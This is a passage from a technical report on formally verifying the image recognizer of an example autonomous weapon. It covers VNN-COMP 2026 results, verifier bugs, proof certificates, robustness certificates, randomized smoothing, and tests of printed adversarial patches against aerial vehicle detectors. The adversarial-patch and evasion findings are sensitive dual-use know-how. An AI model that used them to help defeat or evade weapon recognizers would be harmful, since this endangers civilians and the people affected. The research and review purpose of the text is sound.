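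This result concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are far easier. Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions in the competition within a limit of 116 seconds each, often in a few seconds. These questions concern single outputs of the networks, but whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the closed loop of network and aircraft.

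The example weapon's flight controller could be about as small as an ACAS Xu network. Its target recognizer could not.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The organizers ran them on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each test instance consisted of a trained network, a specification and a time limit. The limit was 20 seconds for some small sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for several image networks, and it averaged 20 minutes for the largest network. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and an incorrect answer lost 150 points. A tool that reported a violation had to supply the counterexample, which the organizers ran through the network.

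The main part of the competition, the regular track, had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, which had also won the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182.

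Almost a third of the instances behind that percentage, 1,080, came from the sentence-classifier benchmark, whose networks have only 30 inputs. The winner settled all of those, and without them its share falls to 91%. Of the 209 instances it failed to settle, 206 came from benchmarks on image recognition, the task that matters for the example weapon.

The image results also do not show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary photographs. For several benchmarks, the proposers removed images that a simple method could already verify, which lowers the success rate compared with a random sample. They also removed most or all of the images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, which raises it.

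One entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. Konstantin Kaulen built it as a deliberately basic reference tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, but never splits. It refuted 1,007 properties, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544, compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of that gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple had no results, though the lack of splitting probably accounts for much of the rest.

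### What the proofs about image networks covered

The table shows the winner's results on ACAS Xu and on the benchmarks most relevant to a camera. A "step" is one unit on the usual 0-to-255 scale for color values.

| Benchmark | Input values | Allowed change | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 | 139 | 47 |
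| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 3,072 | 1 step | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 9,408 | 1 step | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 1 step | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 5,376 | Camera shift of about 0.01 mm, or a tiny rotation | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 1 to 15 units | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Simplified YOLO detector | 8,112 | Size not given | 72 | 66 | 0 |
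| VGG16, photographs | 150,528 | One value to all values; size not given | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | About 1.2 million | Size not given | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A change of one step is half of what the school-bus specification allows. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are also not very accurate. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), first reported on these benchmarks. It puts the accuracy of the networks reused in 2026 at 53% to 55% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 35% for TinyImageNet, which has 200. A robustness proof for such a network shows that its answer stays the same under small changes, but doesn't make the network more accurate.

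These networks were also trained to be easier to verify. When the α,β-CROWN team trained networks purely to have tight interval bounds, the proofs became easy but accuracy was low. Training purely against attacks produced networks that the team described as unverifiable, so it combined the two methods. A contractor who trains a radar recognizer for accuracy alone before sending it for verification should expect worse results than those in the table.

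The MetaRoom benchmark lets the camera move instead of letting each color value change independently. This is closer to what a weapon needs, but the camera moves only 0.01 millimeters, a distance the example weapon covers in a fifth of a microsecond at 50 meters per second.

The traffic-sign result is perhaps the most sobering for a weapons reviewer, because the networks recognize real road signs, two of them with more than 95% accuracy on German signs. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36, so high test accuracy evidently did not prevent small changes to the input from altering the answer. The result may not carry over to other recognizers, because these networks are unusual in restricting most of their weights to +1 and −1.

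The number of parameters, or trained values, is a poor guide to difficulty. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all its instances. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the winner settled only 123 of 200 instances. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with fewer stable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

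VGG16 has 138 million parameters, by far the most of any network in the competition, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow a change to a single color value in the input image, and others allow changes to all 150,528. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the change, and without it a reviewer cannot tell how much the proofs cover. Still, the result shows that the software can carry bounds through a network of this size.

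### From a 52-pixel image to the weapon's camera

A weapon that searches a landscape needs something more like a detector, which labels each object and marks where it is, than a classifier, which gives one label for a whole image. The α,β-CROWN team built the competition's YOLO benchmark from YOLOv2, an early version of a widely used detector, and replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. The resulting network takes color images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values. The example weapon's camera supplies about 151 times as many values, at 640 by 640 pixels, which is a common input size for current YOLO detectors.

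Engineers could shrink the camera image to 52 by 52 pixels before it reached the recognizer. Each side would become about 12 times shorter, so a bus 60 pixels long would shrink to about five pixels. The recognizer might then be easy to verify but unable to tell a bus from a radar vehicle.

The property in the YOLO benchmark also differs from the one the reviewers want. The detector divides the image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. The property holds if at least one of those boxes still detects the original object after the change, so it protects against missed objects. The school-bus specification is meant to prevent the detection of a radar that is not there, so for a detector built this way, the verifier would have to show that none of the 845 boxes reports a radar with enough confidence to permit an attack.

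The competition's Collins Aerospace benchmark included one network with about as many inputs as the weapon's camera supplies. The network has 1.8 million parameters, and the six instances had a total time budget of six hours. Four tools refuted all six properties. Since every property was false, the benchmark did not test whether any tool could prove a true one at that size. The results show that searching for counterexamples works on full-size images, and the example weapon's reviewers can ask for such a search today.

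Engineers outside the competition may find verification harder than these results suggest. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network to find the center of a Lego road for a small robot car. To make verification easier, they reduced the camera images to 112 by 112 grayscale pixels and kept the network to 234,136 parameters. They wanted to prove that a slight change to an image would change the network's output only slightly. Two verifiers could not handle the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and one returned "unknown". α,β-CROWN needed modification to work with a network that outputs coordinates.

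Another tool did produce bounds, but they were almost useless. For a change of about a quarter of a step in each pixel, they allowed the horizontal position to be anywhere from pixel 9 to pixel 107. For a change of about two and a half steps, they allowed any position in the image. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. They may be right, but the bounds could also be wide because the method is imprecise. For the small network described earlier, interval bounds allowed an output as high as 1, although the true output never exceeds 0. To show that the robot's network is that sensitive, the researchers would need actual images on which small changes made its answer jump.

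### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are programs, and programs have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list how many answers from each tool in the regular track were wrong or came without a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Place | Instances settled | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | None listed |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | None listed |
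| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,991 | None listed |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 7 | 2,048 | None listed |
| n2v | 8 | 1,677 | None listed |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both bad counterexamples and false properties reported as proved. The second kind of failure is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed, whereas anyone can catch a bad counterexample by running the input through the network. Agate's developer attributes many of its 955 failures to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. The published totals do not separate the two kinds for the other tools, but 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 failures and 54 of nnenum's 58 came from the sentence-classifier benchmark.

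The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can catch a false "proved" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the counts of wrong answers are minimums. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full marks. But the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT may have found a better method for these networks, but it also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere.

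Two benchmarks do have known answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logic puzzles, 50 solvable and 50 not, into networks using the construction described above. Four tools, including the top two, got all 100 right, while SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on this benchmark. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid so that standard attacks would miss them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool's only penalty came from it.

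Some tools are not designed to produce a proof every time. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV and n2v include a statistical method for large networks that gives only a probability. Even a tool whose method is mathematically sound may ignore the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. A reviewer who receives a result marked "verified" therefore has to ask which tool and method produced it.

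Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It settled only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, a product of years of research, and had no wrong answers listed. That is strong evidence that an AI model can write a very good verifier, but weaker evidence that the verifier is sound. As with verifiers that people write, a bug could still affect a kind of network or property that the competition did not include.

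Running the specification through a second tool helps, but less if the tools share code or methods. For instance, SuperSimple uses the same bound-calculating library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A better remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. If the checker is correct, a proof that passes can be trusted even if the verifier is complicated and has bugs.

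When a verifier refutes a property, others can check the result using the counterexample. For a proved property, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a certificate in the form of a tree. Its branches are the cases into which the verifier split the problem, and each ends in a list of numbers that can be used to check that no counterexample exists in that case.

To prove *y* ≤ 0.2 for the small network, the verifier assumes that some input gives *y* > 0.2 and derives a contradiction. The tree has one split, into *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₁ < *x*₂. In the first case *y* = −*x*₂, so *y* + *x*₂ = 0. But *y* is more than 0.2 and *x*₂ is at least 0, so adding these gives *y* + *x*₂ > 0.2, which is a contradiction. The second case leads to the same contradiction with *x*₁ in place of *x*₂. The certificate lists how many times to count each inequality in the sum, here once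 each. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, adds up the inequalities and checks that the result is a contradiction. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof.

Checking the end of one branch is fast. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and the numbers in them. The checker uses exact fractions, so a rounding error in the verifier cannot go undetected. The difficulty is the number of branches, because the proof tree grows with every split and storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) discusses Marabou, a verifier that produces such trees.

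A certificate can also be correct for a network that differs from the one engineers trained. Engineers usually train a network in one program and convert it to another format for the verifier, and the conversion may subtly change how the network treats, for example, the edges of an image. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining networks inside Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Lean then checks interval and linear bounds, including bounds from outside verifiers, against that single definition. The proof does not cover the fast graphics-processor code that can run the network, so a reviewer still has to trust that this code matches the definition.

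Research on logic solvers, programs that solve problems like 3-SAT, is further along. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write certificate checkers and machine-checked proofs that the checkers are correct, while people reviewed only the specifications. The work uncovered soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. It also exposed a gap in the verification of one of the new checkers. A test version with two exit commands swapped passed verification, yet it printed "verified" for every certificate it should have rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the step that announces the verdict.

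Neural network verification has not reached that stage. VNN-COMP 2026 did not require certificates for proved properties, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. Reviewers could reasonably ask for a certificate now for the example weapon's small flight controller, though the certificate might be very large. For the recognizer, engineers would first need a verifier that can prove a useful property for a 640 by 640 pixel image.

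## Robustness certificates against camouflage, weather and adversarial patches

Most proofs about image networks are robustness certificates, which are proofs that a classifier gives the same answer for every altered version of one given image within stated limits. These altered versions form the perturbation set. An enemy can repaint a vehicle, throw a net over it or wait for fog, so a weapons reviewer needs to know which of these changes the set covers.

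### Measuring the size of a change

Let the color values run from 0 to 1, so that one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale is 1/255, and let *F*(*x*) be the label that the network gives to image *x*. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define the network as robust at *x* with radius *ε* if

***F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε***

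The bars stand for a distance between two images. Researchers mostly use one of two distances:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single color value, max |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ|.
- The L2 distance adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root, √Σ(*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)².

The school-bus specification uses the L-infinity distance with a radius of 2/255 and requires a low radar score rather than an unchanged label. A radius of 8/255, which is demanding for current research, lets each pixel value change by up to about 3% of its range.

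The two distances rank changes very differently. For the example weapon's camera image, with its 1,228,800 color values, some changes have these sizes:

| Change | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| One color value goes from 0 to 255 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value moves by 2 steps | 0.008 | 8.7 |
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 0.031 | 34.8 |
| A 64 by 64 pixel square turns from black to white | 1 | 110.9 |
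| Every value moves by 30 steps | 0.118 | 130.4 |

An L2 radius of 1 allows one color value to change completely. If the change is spread evenly over the image, each value can move by less than a quarter of a step, so an L2 certificate of that size does not cover the school-bus set. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that an attacker can exploit this kind of mismatch, because a certificate for one distance measure may guarantee very little under another.

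### Why fog, paint and patches fall outside the set

An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to make a network misread whatever it appears on. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers 1% of the weapon's image but can change those pixels completely. Its L-infinity size can therefore reach 1, about 32 times the 8/255 limit, and its L2 size can exceed 100. The certificates described below have L2 radii of 2 or less.

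Fog also usually puts an image outside an L-infinity set of 8 steps, even though the scene stays recognizable. Suppose a dark part of a bus has a value of 50, the fog is a light gray of 200, and 20% of the light reaching the camera comes from the fog. The new value is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 80, a change of 30 steps. One such pixel is enough to put the image outside the set. Dust has much the same effect. Camouflage paint or netting changes the colors of a vehicle's surface, often by far more than 8 steps.

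A new viewing angle moves the edges in an image. A shift of even one pixel can change the pixels along the border between a dark vehicle and a bright road by the full contrast between the two. Mangal and colleagues note that no set of this kind can represent all rotations of an image. Engineers can instead limit the angle itself, which is one purpose of semantic verification with simulators and image generators.

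### Certified mistakes

A certificate measures the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the present label is right. Suppose the recognizer labels the photograph of the school bus "radar vehicle" and gives every other image in the perturbation set the same label. This meets the definition of robustness, so a sound verifier will certify the mistake. A recognizer that labeled every image "radar vehicle" would be certified on every image at every radius. Cullen and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that always gives one answer.

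Researchers can avoid this problem in tests because people have already labeled the test images. The images a weapon records in flight have no labels, and a certificate for a test image does not cover them.

The weapon could try to certify each new image during flight, which Mangal and colleagues describe as inference-time certification, and refuse to attack if certification failed. A pass would show that any enemy alteration within the certified limits had not changed the network's answer, but not that the answer was right to begin with. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) reports a practical example, an attack in which certified networks gave altered but natural-looking images both a wrong label and a strong certificate. The pixel changes were large, so the attack did not contradict the proofs.

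Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user gets in the field. A weapon that holds fire by default can use that information, but it will also fail to engage lawful targets whose images it cannot certify.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have a robustness certificate. It is more useful to a reviewer than the number of certificates, which includes certificates for inputs the network misclassifies.

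The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark built from six networks that its proposer had trained to be both accurate and certifiable. The networks classify CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, or TinyImageNet. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each image:

| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
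|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training for the larger set lowers both standard and certified accuracy. A network that misclassifies 43% of ordinary photographs when there are only ten classes would be a poor target recognizer.

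These networks are close to the best available. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared their training method with earlier ones. Their best certified accuracies were 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2 steps and 28.19% on TinyImageNet at 1 step, both slightly below the best in the competition's benchmark. At 8 steps, SortNet led their comparison with 54.84% standard accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, which leaves about six in ten small photographs without a correct, certified answer. SortNet's design limits how quickly the output can change as the input changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also identifies designs of this type as the clear leaders at that radius.

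A low certified accuracy does not prove that a network is fragile. Melis and colleagues began with a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks at 8 steps. It classified 73.55% of ordinary images correctly, and 41.99% of the test images withstood a strong set of standard attacks. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. They then trained a network for certification. It reached 35.84% certified accuracy, but its standard accuracy was almost 20 percentage points lower than the first network's.

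Mangal and colleagues prove that, on average, no attacker who stays within the limits can push a network's accuracy on new images below its certified accuracy, provided that no allowed change alters an image's true label. The proof also assumes that, apart from the attacker's changes, the new images come from the same source as the test images. If engineers photographed their test vehicles in a desert in June, the result does not apply to the same vehicles on wet farmland in November.

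### Certifying larger networks with random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the difficult task of calculating bounds inside a large network. In the standard construction, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes it, the software adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the classifier on them and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the vote cannot change by more than a calculable amount.

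Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and let *p* be the share of all possible noisy copies that receive the winning label. If *p* is more than one half, no change with an L2 size below *R* can alter the result of the vote:

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share *p* of a bell curve below it. If *σ* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 0.58.

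The software can only estimate *p* from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower value, which has a small chance of being wrong. In one experiment, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used 10,000 noisy copies per image and set that chance at 0.1%. The classifier gives no answer if the lower value is below one half.

This method works on large networks because it only runs them and doesn't compute bounds layer by layer. Engineers can therefore apply it to almost any network design and process the copies in parallel.

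Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 steps, is enough to confuse a classifier trained on clean photographs, so engineers can put a denoiser in front of it. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the best results have come from diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise and are also used in many image generators. With these models, engineers can certify an existing classifier, although errors in estimating the noise can reduce accuracy.

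*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists results on ImageNet, whose photographs are far larger than CIFAR-10's and fall into 1,000 classes. An earlier smoothing method achieved a certified accuracy of 45.0% at an L2 radius of 1 and 28.0% at a radius of 2, and methods that use diffusion models do better. But on a 224 by 224 pixel image, a radius of 1 spread evenly over all the color values lets each one change by only about two thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

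Smoothing would also be slow in flight. If the example weapon's recognizer took one millisecond per image, processing 10,000 copies one after another would take 10 seconds, and the weapon would fly 500 meters in that time. To avoid the delay, developers might certify the smoothed recognizer on the ground and install the plain one in the weapon. The certificate would not cover the plain recognizer, because it applies to the vote over the copies and not to the network's answer to a single clean image.

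A network with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change needs only one run per image to certify its answer. If the winning label's lead over every other label is at least *m* and can shrink by at most *K* for each unit of L2 distance, no change smaller than *m*/*K* can alter the answer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents such networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the best of them for radius 1 had 41.0% standard and 22.4% certified accuracy. Smoothing does better at that radius, but the comparison is rough because researchers usually test smoothing on only about 1% of ImageNet's validation images to save time. LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error.

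A reader could easily mistake the effect of a small perturbation set for a strong network. On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training data, they reached a certified accuracy of 81.7%, more than double SortNet's 40.39%, but for a much smaller perturbation set. Their L2 radius was 36/255, or about 0.14. SortNet's set allows every value in an image to move by 8 steps, which has an L2 size of about 1.74, roughly 12 times as large.

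### Certified defenses against patches

Patch defenses use a different perturbation set, which contains every image that can be made by replacing one small region with any content. The region has a fixed size but can be anywhere in the image.

PatchCleanser, a widely used defense, hides parts of the image behind blank rectangles called masks. Engineers arrange the masks so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. To certify a clean test image, they cover it with each pair of masks in turn and check that the classifier always gives the correct label.

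If every pair passes, no single patch of the assumed size can defeat the defense. When an attacker adds such a patch, the mask that covers it restores the correct label, and adding any second mask leaves that label unchanged. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong label, but some second mask will cover the patch and restore the correct one. The defense rejects any label that a second mask can change, so it returns the correct label.

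*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieved 83.9% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy for a square patch covering 2% of the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced PatchCleanser's pairs of masks with a single round of overlapping masks. In tests on three image datasets, with patches covering 0.4% to 3% of the image, it improved certified accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over PatchCleanser.

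A good result on one task may not carry over to another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images for two traffic-sign classifiers, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The classifiers had not been trained on masked signs and misread them. Training with masks raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered standard accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The experiment used only digital patches and one training run per version.

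A conventional masking defense cannot certify an image in the field that already contains a successful patch, although it may still recover the correct label. The certificate requires all masked copies to get the same label as the unmasked image, and the mask that covers the patch produces a different label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at once to distinguish clean images from patched ones. On ImageNet, it achieved 35.1% certified accuracy for patched images, with a patch 16 pixels wide, or about 0.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The guarantee assumes that every image in the field is either clean or has one patch within the size limit.

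For the example weapon, a warning may be enough. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies defenses that warn of a possible patch rather than recover the right label. The weapon could apply the same idea by attacking only if every masked copy of an image scores as a radar. If engineers have checked that a clean image of a bus never scores as a radar behind any single mask, then no patch of the assumed size on that image can cause an attack, because at least one mask will hide the patch and that copy will not score as a radar.

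The masks would have to be large, however. Under the formula of Lyu and colleagues, 100 masks, each 128 pixels square, can cover every position of a 64-pixel patch in the weapon's image. The grid guarantees that one of these masks will completely hide a vehicle 60 pixels long. The weapon therefore could not attack until a radar vehicle filled much more of the image.

A patch on the vehicle also grows in the image as the weapon approaches. A printed square that is 64 pixels wide at 1,000 meters is 128 pixels wide at 500 meters, which the weapon reaches 10 seconds later. The certificate for a 64-pixel patch then no longer applies, even though the enemy has changed nothing.

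Certified defenses for object detectors mostly address missed objects rather than false detections, as does the property in the competition's YOLO benchmark. The 2025 survey describes ObjectSeeker, which improves on earlier defenses and certifies that a detector will still find an object despite a patch meant to hide it.

### Tests with printed patches

Patch certificates assume that an attacker controls every pixel in the patch. A real patch has to work after being printed and captured by a camera in changing light, and results from outdoor tests differ on how often it does.

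In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patches against an older YOLO detector whose internal details they could fully access. A printed patch on a car's roof reduced the detector's score for the presence of an object to between 19.7% and 34.3% of its normal value. The placement that worked best in digital tests was not the best outdoors.

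Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from printed decals seen from above. Their test had limited statistical power, and its upper bound of 13.3% on the success rate does not rule out the 12.1% they had measured in simulation. They also summarize conflicting earlier work. Du and colleagues reported that patches on and near cars worked against an overhead detector, but Hartnett and colleagues found such attacks much harder in practice than earlier studies had suggested. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches meant to conceal vehicles lost effectiveness with distance.

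These results do not support a single estimate of the danger to a weapon. They come from different detectors, distances and measures of success, and an enemy without access to the recognizer may succeed less often than researchers who have it.

The aerial tests also concern hiding vehicles. If a patch hides a radar, the weapon misses a lawful target, which is a military failure but not a breach of distinction. Hiding a civilian vehicle is more serious if the weapon must detect that vehicle to call off a strike on a nearby radar. A printed pattern can also produce a specific wrong label, at least at ground level, which is closer to misclassifying a bus as a radar vehicle. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a classifier labeled altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

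In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, most of the apparent success of adversarial patterns against detectors came from the presence of an object on the vehicle. Once they subtracted the effect of a control of the same size, the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. Luggage on the roof of a bus might therefore affect a recognizer about as much as a pattern designed to fool it.

### Whether certificates are worth having

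For years, researchers proposed defenses that others soon broke with stronger attacks. Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates end this cycle for the changes they cover, because a proof also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. A test against known attacks gives only an upper limit on robustness, which may fall when someone finds a better attack. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit and lets a reviewer compare two recognizers on the same photographs and perturbation set without trusting either contractor's choice of attacks.

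They accept that real attackers need not respect the limits, but they argue that a security-critical system must, at a minimum, be stable under tiny changes. They also argue that nobody can formally define the set of all images that look alike to a person, whereas a verifier can work with a limit on pixel values.

Cullen and colleagues, who include a researcher from DST Group, Australia's defense research agency, think certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". An attacker needs only one change that works, and can choose one the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotating an object. Users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. Certificates can also help an attacker by showing where *not* to look for a successful change, so Cullen and colleagues would restrict access to them. They concede that partial protection still improves security, but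 doubt that users will treat it as partial.

The comparison between recognizers is probably the most useful part of this case for a legal review. The claim to have ruled out an attack is weaker, because the enemy can still use paint, nets and large patches. It also does little to protect the school bus, because nobody is trying to make the bus look like a radar.

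## Using simulators and image generators to specify what a target looks like

A robustness certificate covers only near copies of one photograph. The example weapon's reviewers want to know whether the recognizer scores radar vehicles high and other objects low, from every direction and in all the weather the weapon may encounter. To prove even that it scores radar vehicles high, engineers would need a set *X* containing every image of a radar vehicle that the camera could take, and nobody knows how to write that set down.

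### The perception specification problem

The difficulty does not arise for a network whose inputs are physical measurements. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) quotes a property that engineers wrote for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. Engineers can express "directly ahead" and "approaching" as ranges for the network's five inputs, but they can't express "radar vehicle" as ranges for pixels, because almost any value of a single pixel is possible whether or not the picture contains a radar vehicle.

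Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. Engineers usually use small regions around known images instead, so the result is again a robustness certificate.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that formal requirements for a perception network may be ill-posed. They point out that requirements for the whole vehicle are often much easier to state. For example, it is hard to define a traffic lane by the brightness of pixels, but easy to say that a car must stay in its lane.

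### Joining an image generator to the recognizer

Semantic verification replaces the missing formula with a program. A generator *G* turns a few meaningful numbers, such as distance, angle and haze, into an image. Engineers feed that image directly into the recognizer *f* and verify the two as one network:

**For every *s* in *S* and every *z* in *Z*, the output *f*(*G*(*s*, *z*)) lies in *Y*.**

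Here *s* describes the geometry of the scene and *z* describes other variation, such as lighting. The verifier divides a handful of inputs into cases instead of 1,228,800 color values.

A generator with a built-in haze formula also preserves the relationship between pixels. Suppose a bus has a brightness of 50, the road beside it has 100, and a share *h* of the light comes from haze with a brightness of 200. The bus pixel becomes 50 + 150*h* and the road pixel becomes 100 + 100*h*. If *h* runs from 0 to 0.5, the road is always brighter than the bus by 50 − 50*h*, which is at least 25. The verifier can prove this from the formula. If it receives only separate ranges for the pixels, 50 to 125 for the bus and 100 to 150 for the road, it must also allow for a bus at 125 beside a road at 100, which no amount of haze produces.

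Engineers can write the generator by hand or train it. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds its generator from geometric transformations that a verifier can bound. Complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric formula, so other researchers train a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from the training images. Either way, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

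### Competition benchmarks built this way

Ladner and colleagues describe several benchmarks of this type from the 2026 verification competition. In one, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view from a car with another vehicle at that distance. The images are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The discriminator, which was trained together with the generator, then estimates the distance from the image. The property holds if, for a small range of inputs, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the chosen distance. This shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but the property could still hold if both had learned the same wrong apparent size for a vehicle at 20 meters.

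Another benchmark uses handwritten digits. Its generator takes an image of a digit and a code for a distortion, in this case a slant, and produces the distorted image. The verifier must show that the classifier identifies the digit correctly for every code near an average one. Since the generator learns the distortion from examples, engineers might train a similar one on mud or dust, for which they have no simple formula. However, a reviewer would find the result hard to interpret, because the distance between codes has no unit such as degrees of slant.

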